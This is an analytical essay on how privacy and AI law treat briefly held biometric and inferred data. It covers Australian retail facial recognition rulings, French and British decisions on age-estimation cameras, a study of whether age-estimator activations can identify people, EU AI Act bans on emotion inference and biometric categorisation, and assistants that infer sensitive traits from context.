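Kmart's case will be a better test. In 2025 Kind found that the discount chain had also broken the law by scanning everyone who entered 28 of its stores, as iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports. Kmart was looking for refund fraud, a much weaker reason than armed threats to staff. The OAIC expects the tribunal to hear Kmart's challenge in early 2027. If Kmart wins, the critics will have been largely right about the consequences of the Bunnings ruling.

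Even a strict test applies to only one business at a time. If twenty shops in a mall each pass, a visitor may have her face checked twenty times in an afternoon, and the test doesn't require anyone to consider those checks together. In 2023 the Australian government promised new protections for facial recognition, which could address this, but it had not introduced them when the LSJ discussed the ruling. In the regulator's surveys, the share of Australians who count the technology among their biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026.

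### Wrong matches and wrong entries

Deletion gave people whose faces did not match anyone on the list most of the protection it can offer. A few milliseconds after the scan, there was no vector for a thief to steal or Bunnings to reuse, so this system kept no record of who had visited which store. The argument that nobody could rebuild a face from a vector is weaker, because a company that keeps a vector can recognise the same person on her next visit without reconstructing her face. Bunnings recognised the people on its list this way.

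Deleting the faces that don't match does not help a customer whom the system wrongly matches, just as it did not help Shaun Thompson in London. Kind warned that such a customer could be thrown out of the store or reported to the police. Bunnings' system produced some false matches, but staff checked every match before acting, and the tribunal thought this was an adequate safeguard. Staff checks are a real safeguard, though the officers' doubts about the match did not protect Thompson. The tribunal treated the remaining risk of error as another reason to tell customers about the system.

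Staff checks protect someone who should never have been on the list even less. Suppose a store manager wrongly suspects a customer of belonging to a gang of thieves and adds her picture. The next time she comes in, the software matches her correctly, and an employee compares the two images and confirms that she is the same person. The check doesn't test whether the original suspicion was fair. The 4.17 milliseconds also doesn't apply to her, because her data stay on the central server and in the stores for as long as she is on the list.

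The remedies available to her apply to the list and what staff do with it. The OAIC tells retailers to set up a process for adding and reviewing entries, to keep them accurate, and to let people see and correct their data, in most cases within 30 days of a request. She can make that request only if she knows or suspects that the list exists, so the missing notices are more serious for her than for a customer whose data the system deleted at once.

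From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must also disclose when a company uses a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The OAIC says these could include decisions that restrict access to premises or essential goods. Because the duty depends on the decision's effect, it can apply even if the company holds a person's facial data only briefly.

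## Guessing age from a face: are passing activations biometric data?

Some French tobacconists installed cameras that guessed whether a customer was old enough to buy cigarettes, a more modest task than Bunnings' search for particular people. The software ran inside the shop and deleted the images quickly, but in July 2025 France's data protection authority, CNIL, found the cameras neither necessary nor proportionate.

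CNIL did not have to decide whether a system that outputs only an age could still briefly hold biometric data. To guess an age, a neural network computes activations from a face, much as a language model does from a letter. Those activations may be biometric data if they are distinctive enough to recognise the person.

### The cameras in French tobacco shops

French retailers must check a customer's age before selling tobacco. According to *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, AI cameras in tobacco shops scanned customers' facial features and showed a green or red light depending on whether the customer seemed to be over a set age, typically 18 or 21. The cameras did not store the images or send them to an outside server. PPC Land's *French data watchdog rejects AI age cameras in tobacco shops* adds that they analysed faces continuously.

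CNIL consulted the businesses and groups involved before it took a position, as the Polish regulator UODO reported in *CNIL rozpoczyna proces konsultacji ws. kamer „rozszerzonych” do sprawdzania wieku* (2025). CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) repeats the conclusion and reminds tobacconists that they must still ask customers for proof of age. The position concerns this type of device in general and is not a penalty against a particular shop.

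CNIL stated, in a passage quoted by Lewis Silkin, that the cameras "can only estimate the age of people, without certainty". The seller therefore has to ask for proof of age anyway, so the scan adds little and is hard to defend as necessary. Bunnings had a stronger case for necessity because the Australian tribunal accepted that no other method could find repeat offenders as reliably, whereas French law already prescribed a more reliable way to check age than the camera.

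A supporter of the cameras could reply that an identity card reveals much more than a guess does, including a name and an exact date of birth. If a green light let a 50-year-old skip the card, the scan might reduce the data she hands over. But a green light doesn't replace proof of age under French law, so she would face both checks unless Parliament changed the law.

CNIL's other objection would still apply after such a change. The GDPR gives people a right to object to some kinds of processing, but the camera analyses a customer's face before she reaches the counter, so she can't exercise that right. The cameras also scanned people who only wanted a newspaper. CNIL wrote that the devices carried inherent risks to people's rights "despite certain guarantees such as local data processing and rapid deletion of images". It worried that such surveillance would become normal.

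The anti-smoking group Addictions France welcomed CNIL's position in *Caméras « augmentées » pour estimer l’âge* (2025) and argued that no technology should replace the retailer's own checks. Another group, Génération sans tabac, described the cameras as facial recognition in *“Augmented” cameras in tobacco shops* (2025). The trade publication Biometric Update objected in *Age estimation at the shop, age verification online* that the group had misunderstood the technology, and that a camera which records no biometric data poses little threat to privacy. Even if Biometric Update is right about the technology, its objection doesn't answer CNIL, whose conclusion did not depend on whether the data were biometric.

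France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, has also treated analysis as a separate step that needs its own justification. *Municipality of Nice* (2026) concerned software that analysed images from cameras at school entrances. The city could lawfully film there, but the court held, according to its own summary, that no law authorised the city to analyse the images systematically with algorithms. A rule based only on retention would produce roughly the opposite result.

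### Yoti's selfie check in the UK

The British regulator, the ICO, reached a conclusion more favourable to Yoti, a company that estimates ages from selfies. Yoti took part in the ICO's "sandbox", a programme that advises organisations developing new products. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2022) describes how the tool works. The user shows her face to a camera, and the software isolates the face and feeds its pixels into a neural network as numbers. The network returns an estimated age in 1 to 1.5 seconds, and Yoti deletes the image. The user doesn't have to register or show a document.

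The ICO concluded that this did not involve special category data, because Yoti was sorting people by age and not trying to identify them. It distinguished the tool from live facial recognition in public places, which aims to identify people, for example by comparing their faces with a watchlist. It assumed for the analysis that the data were biometric, but did not decide whether they were. It thought the answer would make little difference to Yoti's obligations.

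The case led the ICO to rewrite its general guidance. Under the old text, any organisation that used biometrics to learn something about a person had to comply with Article 9, the GDPR's rules on special category data. Under the new text, such use was "likely" to count as identification, and an organisation that disagreed had to document its reasons and evidence.

Yoti claimed more than the ICO found. The company had said that its technology "does not create or use biometric facial geometry", according to Biometric Update's *Yoti says no biometric data in age estimation tech*. It made a similar statement to the Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025). The ICO neither confirmed nor rejected the claim, and relied on Yoti's explanation of how the tool worked.

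The promise of deletion covers the people whose ages Yoti checks. To extend the tool to children aged 6 to 12, Yoti needed many photographs of children whose ages it knew. It collected them from parents through a website and from schools in South Africa, with parental consent. A system that processes faces ephemerally can therefore still depend on a collection of other people's faces.

The French and British findings are compatible, since the ICO asked which category the data belonged to and CNIL asked whether the shops needed to process the data at all. Yoti users also start the check themselves, whereas the French cameras analysed whoever was in front of them. British supermarkets tested a setting between these two in 2022. Computer Weekly's *UK government completes trials of age estimation technology* reports that four of nine official trials used Yoti's software, in some cases at self-checkouts.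 A scan at the till involves only customers buying alcohol, so CNIL's objection to general surveillance would be weaker there. Its objection about necessity would still apply if staff had to check a document anyway.

### Data that can identify and data used to identify

The GDPR uses a test of capability to decide whether data are biometric and a test of purpose to decide whether biometric data get special protection. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9 gives these data special protection only if an organisation processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

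A film studio that makes a precise 3D scan of an actor's face to animate a character has data that could identify him, but it already knows who he is and isn't using the scan to find out. The scan probably meets the capability test but fails the purpose test, so the biometric part of Article 9 wouldn't apply.

Age estimators rely on an exception that follows from the purpose test. It appears in paragraphs 80 and 81 of *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2019), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators. One of the EDPB's examples is a shop that adapts advertisements to the age and gender of the customer in front of a screen. If the system only detects those characteristics to classify people, and creates no template to identify them, Article 9 doesn't apply. A template is a numerical description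 of a face, like the vector sets at Bunnings.

The Board reaches the opposite result for a shop that uses facial recognition to show customers personalised advertisements. That shop needs explicit consent from everyone the camera captures, even if it deletes the templates as fast as it can. The Board also treats recognising a returning visitor as unique identification. In these examples, the result depends on the purpose of the processing, however quickly the data is deleted. The exception covers only systems that process no other special category data, so guessing ethnicity would be enough to bring software under Article 9.

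The exception has become less secure. In *Position*, a paper on whether age estimators process biometric data, Nikita Marshalkin (2026) notes that the Board took a broader view of biometric data in its 2022 guidelines on police facial recognition, and that some national authorities now read the 2019 exception narrowly. Marshalkin is an engineer at Sumsub, an identity verification company that sells an age estimator.

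Marshalkin thinks whether data can identify someone should matter more than why a company created them. He argues that the purpose hardly affects the harm, because people can't replace their faces after a leak. This is a good argument about harm, but it doesn't match the wording of Article 9, which covers biometric data only when they are processed to identify someone. On the ICO's reading, an age estimator stays outside the biometric part of Article 9 even if its activations could identify everyone.

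Other laws depend more on capability, or something close to it. Under the EU's AI Act, data can be biometric even if they can't identify anyone. In the US, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers a "scan of hand or face geometry". It excludes photographs but can apply once software extracts measurements from one, and people can claim $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. The case law is not entirely uniform. According to Marshalkin, courts have consistently applied the law to such extraction whatever the company meant to do with the result, as in *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022). But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law covers only face data that can identify a person.

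So a company in Illinois has a strong financial reason to show that its age estimator either measures no face geometry or can't recognise anyone. Yoti's statement about "facial geometry" addresses the first claim, and Marshalkin set out to test the second.

### Testing whether age estimators recognise people

Marshalkin tested 14 models. Seven estimated age, sometimes together with gender or race. Three detected emotion, sex, or whether someone was holding up a fake face. Three were general-purpose image models, and one, ArcFace, was a face recogniser included for comparison. Marshalkin discloses in the paper that his employer developed two of the models, the "commercial age estimator" and a sex estimator.

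The test was whether a model's activations could show that two photographs were of the same person:

1. Marshalkin fed both photographs into the model and copied the activations at several layers.
2. He averaged each layer's activations across the image, which gave one list of numbers per photograph.
3. He measured how similar the two lists were.
4. If the similarity passed a threshold, he counted the pair as a match.

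Such a system's false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of images of different people that it accepts as a match. Its false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs of images of the same person that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so a result means little unless it includes both rates.

For example, US federal guidelines for checking identity allow an FMR of at most 0.01%, or one in 10,000, and recommend an FNMR below 5%. The EU's border system allows an FMR of 0.05% and requires an FNMR below 1%. Marshalkin mostly reported results at an FMR of 1%, 100 times the US limit. The easiest benchmark has only 3,000 pairs of different people, too few to reliably measure an error rate of one in 10,000.

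He used three standard sets of photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the easiest, contains ordinary pictures of public figures. AgeDB-30 pairs photographs of the same person taken up to 30 years apart. CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile.

On LFW, at a false match rate of 1%, the age estimators missed 27% to 95% of true pairs even at their best layer, while ArcFace missed 0.23%. On the other two benchmarks, they missed 80% to 99%. Marshalkin concludes from this that age estimation models "cannot identify individuals" and perform "at or near chance".

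This is a fair description of the weakest models but not of the best one. At an FMR of 1%, a model whose output carried no information about identity would miss about 99% of true pairs. SSR-Net, a small age estimator, came close to that, missing 95%. The commercial estimator missed 27%, far more than ArcFace, but it still matched nearly three-quarters of the true pairs without being trained to do so.

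Marshalkin also argues from the AgeDB-30 results that the features useful for estimating age are unrelated to identity, since age estimators did badly on faces decades apart in age. But the general-purpose models did about equally badly. Only a dedicated face recogniser seems to do well on this benchmark, so the results show little about age estimators in particular.

### Adding a probe

Simple averaging might hide information in the activations, so Marshalkin also ran an experiment with a probe, a small model trained to extract a particular fact from another model's activations. He left each original model unchanged and trained the probe on that model's last layer, with the same large collection of labelled faces that was used to train ArcFace.

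With the probe, the commercial age estimator's FNMR on LFW fell from 27% to 2%, again at an FMR of 1%, the best result of any probed model. The FNMR of a general-purpose classifier trained on everyday objects fell from 76% to 9%, while SSR-Net's fell only from 95% to 81%.

The probed commercial estimator still did poorly on the harder tests, missing 67% of pairs on AgeDB-30 and 28% on CFP-FP at 1% FMR. At the much stricter 0.01%, it missed 17% on LFW, 91% on AgeDB-30 and 68% on CFP-FP. Marshalkin points out that all three figures are well above the 5% in the US guidelines.

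How much the harder benchmarks matter depends on what someone would do with the activations. A selfie for an age check usually shows a clear frontal view, and anyone trying to recognise its owner would probably have a fairly recent photograph to compare. LFW is closer to that situation than a test using pictures taken 30 years apart. The profile test is more relevant to a camera mounted high in a shop.

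### A search among 1,001 people

Error rates for pairs are easier to interpret when applied to a search. Suppose an employer obtains the activations from one age check on a pornography site and wants to know which of its 1,001 employees took it. It has a photograph of each employee, runs them all through the same model with the probe, and compares each result with the one from the age check. Only one of those 1,001 comparisons is with the right person.

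At an FMR of 1%, each of the 1,000 others has a 1% chance of a false match, so the search returns about ten wrong faces. At an FNMR of 2%, it also returns the right face 98% of the time, so the employer gets a list of about eleven people.

The table repeats the calculation for different settings, using the LFW error rates. It assumes that the employees' photographs are about as easy to compare as those in the benchmark.

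| Activations from | FMR | Wrong faces per search, on average | Chance that the right person is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial age estimator, no probe | 1% | 10 | 73% |
| Commercial age estimator, no probe | 0.01% | 0.1 | 36% |
| Commercial age estimator with probe | 1% | 10 | 98% |
| Commercial age estimator with probe | 0.01% | 0.1 | 83% |
| ArcFace | 1% | 10 | 99.8% |
| ArcFace | 0.01% | 0.1 | 99.7% |

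Whether narrowing 1,001 people to eleven counts as identifying someone depends on the legal standard. Under the ICO's 2024 guidance, as Marshalkin quotes it, the test is whether the data single someone out "with accuracy", leaving aside other information the organisation may hold. A list of eleven fails that test. But the employer does have other information, and if it knows that the visitor was a man who was off work that afternoon, the list may shrink to one. Each of the other ten people on the list could also face an accusation.

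Marshalkin accepts that a facial image is personal data, so the GDPR's general protection applies whether or not the activations count as biometric data. The dispute is only about whether the additional rules for biometric data also apply.

The stricter setting is harder to reconcile with Marshalkin's conclusion than the list of eleven. With an FNMR of 17%, the right person appears in 83% of searches, and a wrong face appears in only about one in ten. In roughly three searches out of four, the employer would get only the correct name. These figures are rough because LFW has so few pairs of different people, and the results get worse as the group grows. Among a million strangers, the same setting would return about 100 wrong faces. The government thresholds are meant for judging whether a system is reliable enough for official identity checks, such as at a border gate, where an FNMR of 17%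 would be a failure. Someone who wants to expose one person in a small group can use a much less accurate system.

### Whether the probe makes it a new system

Marshalkin replies that adding a probe creates a different product, a face recogniser that takes the age estimator's activations as its input. In his view, the experiment shows what information the activations hold, but the original product never uses them to recognise anyone. Photographs also contain enough information to identify people, since face recognition works on them, but under the GDPR's preamble they become biometric data only when someone processes them by specific technical means that allow identification. He argues that if activations were biometric because someone could train a probe on them, photographs would be biometric too.

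This account of what an age-check company does is convincing. The fact that someone else could build a tool that recognises returning users does not mean that Yoti's tool does. The account also explains why a test based only on capability would cover too many systems. When Marshalkin added a probe to a model trained to classify everyday objects, it missed only 9% of true pairs, yet few people would call every such model a biometric system.

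The comparison with photographs is weaker than it looks, though. The legal definition covers data that result from specific technical processing. Activations, unlike an untouched photograph, result from such processing, so a regulator could consistently treat the two differently. The probe is also only partly responsible for the recognition. Marshalkin trained the same kind of probe on every model, and its miss rate ranged from 2% to 88%, so much of the difference must come from information already in the activations.

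Marshalkin's position gets more support from the fact that, while an age check is running, the photograph is usually in the same computer's memory as the activations. A thief who can copy one can probably copy the other, and an ordinary face recogniser works much better on the photograph. The activations therefore add little risk if the company deletes both together, but they add more if they outlast the photograph or are sent elsewhere without it. For instance, a phone might run the model's first layers and send the resulting activations to a server. The company could truthfully say that the selfie never left the phone, but the server would hold activations that might identify the user, much as researchers can sometimes recover text from a language model's activations.

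### Regulating stored templates and leaving activations alone

Marshalkin asks regulators to distinguish "transient processing from template storage". Clearview AI, which kept a searchable database of billions of face images, is the obvious case for strict rules. French and Italian authorities each fined it €20 million. The biometric rules would not cover an age estimator that discards its activations within milliseconds. To apply the distinction, regulators would check what each stage of the system passes on. They could audit any flow of facial features or templates, even if the final output is only an age. Developers would document what their models keep and publish face-matching results.

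The proposal would handle the phone example well, because an auditor can see the numbers as they pass from one stage to another. It would also let companies that want to keep children off unsuitable websites do so without following rules written for face databases.

The argument that storage is what matters is hard to reconcile with the Bunnings case. The Australian stores also discarded nearly every shopper's template within milliseconds. By that argument, Bunnings processed no biometric data about the people who didn't match, which is close to what Bunnings argued, unsuccessfully. Marshalkin could answer that Bunnings' software was built to recognise faces and would fail his benchmark test. That answer is sound, but since both an age estimator and a match-and-delete system delete their data within moments, it distinguishes them by what their numbers can be used for and what the operator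 wants from them, rather than by storage.

A better version of the rule would exempt passing activations only if the operator isn't trying to recognise anyone, the activations stay inside the system, and the operator deletes them along with the photograph. Benchmark results like Marshalkin's could then be evidence of how much harm a failure would cause. They are less suitable as the sole test for an exemption, because a better probe could change the result without any change to the product.

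The French cameras would still have failed under this version, because an exemption from the biometric rules leaves the rest of the GDPR in place, including the requirement that a shop needs to analyse the faces of the people who walk in. Marshalkin notes, however, that CNIL's 2022 guidance accepts online facial age estimation if the user consents and the processing stays on her device.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking compliance. Marshalkin concedes that an age estimator built on top of a face recogniser would retain identity "by construction", and says that no such model is in use. A company that sells both age estimation and face recognition might save money by running them on one shared network, and a customer who sees only an estimated age could not tell. His paper lists the design of Sumsub's own estimator as "proprietary", so a regulator would need the company's cooperation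 to repeat the paper's most important test.

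## The EU ban on inferring emotions at work: a rule on the inference itself

Quick deletion didn't decide the German and Australian cases, but it helped the operators once judges weighed the intrusion against its purpose. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a few practices without any such weighing. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by race, religion, sexual orientation and similar traits. An employer that breaks either ban can't defend itself by showing that it deleted everything within a second.

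The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* welcomes the emotion ban, a late addition to the original 2021 proposal. The main official explanation of the bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can settle what the bans mean.

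### What counts as inferring an emotion

The Commission divides the emotion ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells the system in the EU, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. The ban can therefore apply to both the vendor and the employer.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. It does so in a workplace or an educational institution. Job applicants, volunteers and people working from home count too.
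4. Its purpose is neither medical nor safety-related.

None of these is about storage, and neither are the conditions of Article 5(1)(g). The legislators did include a deletion duty in another part of the same article. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, shows that police may start live facial recognition without permission in an emergency. If a judge or independent authority then refuses permission, the police must stop and immediately delete the data, results and outputs. The lack of a similar duty in the other two bans is therefore unlikely to be an oversight.

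The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly. Detecting that an employee is smiling doesn't count as inferring an emotion, but inferring that she is happy does. A vendor can't avoid the ban by calling the result an "angry attitude". The ban doesn't cover pain or fatigue, because the Act classes them as physical states. The Commission also includes intentions, although Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, argues that the ban doesn't cover intentions.

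The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that the systems are unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page explanation for employers and schools from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, likewise states that AI cannot reliably infer human emotions from data. The second reason is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor. Better models could weaken the first reason, but they would strengthen the second, because an accurate reading of staff moods gives an employer more power than a poor one.

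### Biometric data that needn't identify anyone

The European Commission reads the ban in Article 5(1)(f) as covering only inferences from biometric data. The article itself doesn't mention biometric data, and the Commission takes this limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system". Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen takes the same approach in its longer guidance on the ban, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*.

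The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing relating to a person's body or behaviour. This follows the GDPR's definition but drops its requirement that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification.

This removes the argument that mattered for age estimators. Suppose software measures the pitch, loudness and pace of five seconds of speech. Those measurements probably couldn't pick one speaker out of 300, so they might not be biometric data under the GDPR. They are biometric data under the AI Act if they relate to an identifiable person, and an employer usually knows whose headset the sound came from. A company could point to recital 14 in the preamble, under which courts should interpret the Act's definition in light of the GDPR's. But the same recital lists emotion recognition among the uses of biometric data, which makes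 little sense if the data must also identify someone.

### A call centre that stores nothing

A hypothetical call centre scores its agents' stress during calls. The software cuts each agent's speech into five-second clips and measures the voice, and a model turns the measurements into a score from 0 to 100. If the score passes 80, a supervisor sees a red light next to the agent's name. Each new clip overwrites the last, so by the end of the shift no recordings, measurements or scores remain.

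*EU AI Act Shock* (Scott, 2026) describes vendors pitching such a product, an "agent wellbeing" dashboard that infers emotions from voice data and shows them as emoji faces beside agents' names.

The call centre is using an AI system in a workplace, and voice measurements are biometric data. The ban also seems to cover stress, though the employer's best argument is that stress is a physical state, like fatigue. The European Commission doesn't accept general stress monitoring as a health or safety measure, and it would hardly need to rule that out if stress were outside the ban. Calling the product a wellbeing tool doesn't help, because the Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and says that a system to detect burnout or depression among staff would remain illegal.

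So the ban very probably applies, and the overwriting doesn't affect any of the conditions, though a regulator might set a lower fine because of it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. The employer would be liable even if the vendor's terms of use prohibited monitoring staff in this way.

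Small changes to the system can produce a different result, on the Commission's reading:

| Change to the system | Does the emotion ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It scores the wording of agents' chat messages | No | Written text is not biometric data |
| It scores the rhythm of their typing | Yes | Keystroke patterns are biometric data |
| It scores only the customers' voices | No | The ban protects staff and students |
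| It warns drivers who are getting tired | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| It gives agents private feedback for training | No | The results can't affect their jobs |

The exemption for text is the hardest to defend. An agent who types "I can't take another shift like this" has revealed more about her state of mind than a tremor in her voice would, and her employer has the same power over her in both cases. The exemption may also let employers avoid the ban by using software to transcribe the call, delete the audio and score only the words. Since Article 5(1)(f) itself doesn't mention biometric data, a court could extend the ban to text. But the Commission wants a narrow interpretation of all the bans because the fines are so high. The GDPR still applies to the messages either way.

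Scoring customers' emotions can help call-centre agents deal with angry callers, but the employer has to keep the agent's voice out of the analysis, since both people are on the same call. The system would also count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments postponed those duties for many systems to 2027 or 2028, so the rules for monitoring staff and monitoring customers differ more now than they will once the duties apply.

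A fatigue alarm doesn't need the safety exception, because it doesn't infer an emotion. If the same camera also detected anger, the employer would need the exception, which the European Commission limits to protecting life and health, so preventing theft isn't enough. The Commission would allow an employer to measure stress or poor concentration in someone who works with dangerous machines or chemicals, but not to use the readings to judge that person's performance.

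The Commission allows emotion inference for training if the results don't reach HR staff and can't affect the agent's assessment or promotion. This exemption depends on who sees the output and how it is used, and nothing in the wording of Article 5(1)(f) supports it. It may well be sensible, since private feedback doesn't add to the employer's power, but a court that follows the text closely might reject it.

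### Sorting people by race, religion or sexual orientation

The ban in Article 5(1)(g) applies everywhere, not just at work. It covers systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list is shorter than the GDPR's list of special categories and leaves out health. It doesn't include age either, so neither the French tobacconists' cameras nor Yoti's selfie check would break this ban.

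One of the Commission's examples is a social network that analyses users' photos to guess their political orientation and shows them matching political messages. The network could make a new guess each time a page loads, use it to choose a message and then delete it. A retention rule would hardly restrict this design, but Article 5(1)(g) bans it.

The ban also covers systems that are only claimed to work, such as one that supposedly detects religion from a person's face. But the Commission excludes categorisation by clothes or accessories, so software that guesses someone's religion from a headscarf or a cross is outside the ban, although its guess is likely to be more accurate than one from the face. As with typed messages, whether the ban applies depends more on the type of input than on how much the system learns about the person.

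The ban also doesn't cover a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own faces. It doesn't cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets either. Developers use such labels to check, for example, whether a set of training photos includes enough people of each ethnicity.

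### When deletion is a condition: checking for bias

A developer often needs data on the characteristics that discrimination law protects to find out whether a system discriminates. Suppose a tool for ranking job applicants shortlists 30% of applicants from the ethnic majority and 18% of equally qualified applicants from a minority. Nobody can detect that gap without knowing the applicants' ethnicity.

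The AI Act allows this use of special category data, on conditions that include deletion. The provision was originally Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU replaced it with Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the publication of the regulation that made this change. That regulation is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR, which is still under negotiation. Article 4a also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems, if the bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

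The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, the company must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse by technical means and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to anyone else or let them see it.
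- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

Here, limited retention is one of the conditions that make a sensitive computation lawful. A company can keep the data while it corrects a model, which can take weeks. Deleting the data on time isn't enough, because a company that had shared applicants' ethnicity with a client would still break the rule.

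The two approaches fit the harms involved. In a bias check, the developer wants to know how the tool treats a group and has no need to act on any one applicant's ethnicity. The main danger is that someone later steals the data or uses them for something else, and deletion protects well against that. With the stress scores, the supervisor can act as soon as the red light appears, so deleting the score that evening comes too late to protect the agent.

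Because Article 5(1)(g) exempts the labelling of datasets, whether it bans an inference can depend on the purpose. Two companies could run the same model on the same photos, for the same length of time, to infer race from faces. The article allows this if the company uses the labels to check whether its training data are balanced, but bans it if the company uses them to decide which customers see an advertisement.

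### If nobody asked the model to read emotions

The bans are easiest to apply to products built for one task, but many companies now use general multimodal models, which take in speech, images and text. Suppose an employer gives its staff a voice assistant for computer problems. An employee calls in a panic before a deadline, and the assistant answers more slowly and gently than usual. The model's activations probably encode the difference between panicked and calm speech, although neither the developer nor the employer asked for that and no emotion score appears anywhere.

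Parts of the European Commission's guidelines suggest that the ban could apply. The Commission says the bans cover general-purpose systems and that "use" includes misuse. A footnote extends the second condition to technology that is "capable of inferring emotions" when a vendor puts it on the market. The Commission also writes that employers should not use a general-purpose system at work if it can infer emotions, unless an exception applies. Taken literally, that would keep many ordinary voice assistants out of offices and schools.

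There are stronger arguments that the ban doesn't cover a voice assistant that merely adjusts its tone. The Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose. Recital 44, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, refers to systems "intended to be used to detect the emotional state of individuals". The Commission also considers cameras that scan a football crowd for aggression to be outside the ban, even though they inevitably scan the stewards too, because their main aim isn't to assess employees. The operator must still use safeguards and make sure that the stewards don't suffer for it. The voice assistant has an even weaker connection to assessing staff.

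The ban therefore probably doesn't cover an emotion that a model registers only internally. It would apply if the employer asked the same model to analyze calls and report which agents sounded irritated. The case is harder if the employer asks only for a summary of each call, but the model keeps adding remarks such as "the agent sounded frustrated". The first such remark looks like an accident. But if managers go on to use the remarks in appraisals, the employer is using the system to infer emotions, even though it asked only for summaries.

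Legislators have dealt with general-purpose systems more clearly elsewhere. The July 2026 amendments added bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), these bans took effect on 2 December. A vendor breaks them if its system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The amendments did not change the wording of the emotion ban.

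Copying that test into the emotion ban would help with the unwanted remarks in call summaries, because an investigator can reproduce them. It would do little in the case of the panicked employee and the voice assistant, where there may be no visible result to reproduce.

### What an inspector could check

Denmark divides supervision of the Act's bans among several authorities. *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, a guide from the digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), assigns the emotion ban to the agency, the ban on biometric sorting to the data protection authority, and parts of the supervision to the court administration. In September 2026 the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices. The industries inspected included telemarketing.

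If the employer had bought a dedicated stress monitor, an inspector at the call centre could learn its purpose from the sales brochure, the contract and the supervisor's screen. With a general-purpose model, the best evidence would be the employer's instructions to it and any reports it produced. Vendors may have some of this evidence. The Commission expects them to act when they learn of misuse, but it doesn't want them to monitor their customers generally.

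The inspector could also have actors record 200 sentences twice, once calmly and once in distress, and play both versions to the system. If the distressed versions led to more alerts or worse ratings, the speaker's tone would be affecting how the employer treats staff. This wouldn't quite prove that the system infers emotions, since a shaky voice can also cause transcription errors, but the inspector could ask the employer to explain the difference. A system that produced the same results for both versions would pass, even if its activations differed.

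Looking inside the model wouldn't settle the matter. A probe might detect distress in the activations, but, as with the age estimators, this would show what information they contain, not whether anyone uses it. Many speech models would probably fail a test based on such a probe, including some that only transcribe.

Deletion also makes the ban harder to enforce. If the call centre overwrites every score after five seconds, an inspector who arrives a week after a complaint will find no scores. The agents may remember being called into the supervisor's office, but they can't show what was on the screen. The inspector would have to see the system running or obtain its code and settings, and an employer with advance notice could switch the scoring off.

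## Personal assistants that infer what they were never told

The AI Act's bans work best against products built or bought to detect a particular trait. A personal assistant can infer the same traits without being asked. It has access to a user's emails, past chats and records, and it writes to other people on her behalf. A conclusion about her health may exist only while the model drafts a reply, but the reply can still reveal it to her employer.

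This is in-context inference, drawing a conclusion about a person from text or images supplied at the time of use, without training on data about that person. It can happen without the provider storing anything new, so a retention rule may have nothing to apply to.

### A fridge for the insulin

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an assistant's routine emails reveal facts that they never state. In one example, an assistant arranging a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The travel coordinator can infer the diabetes from these requests.

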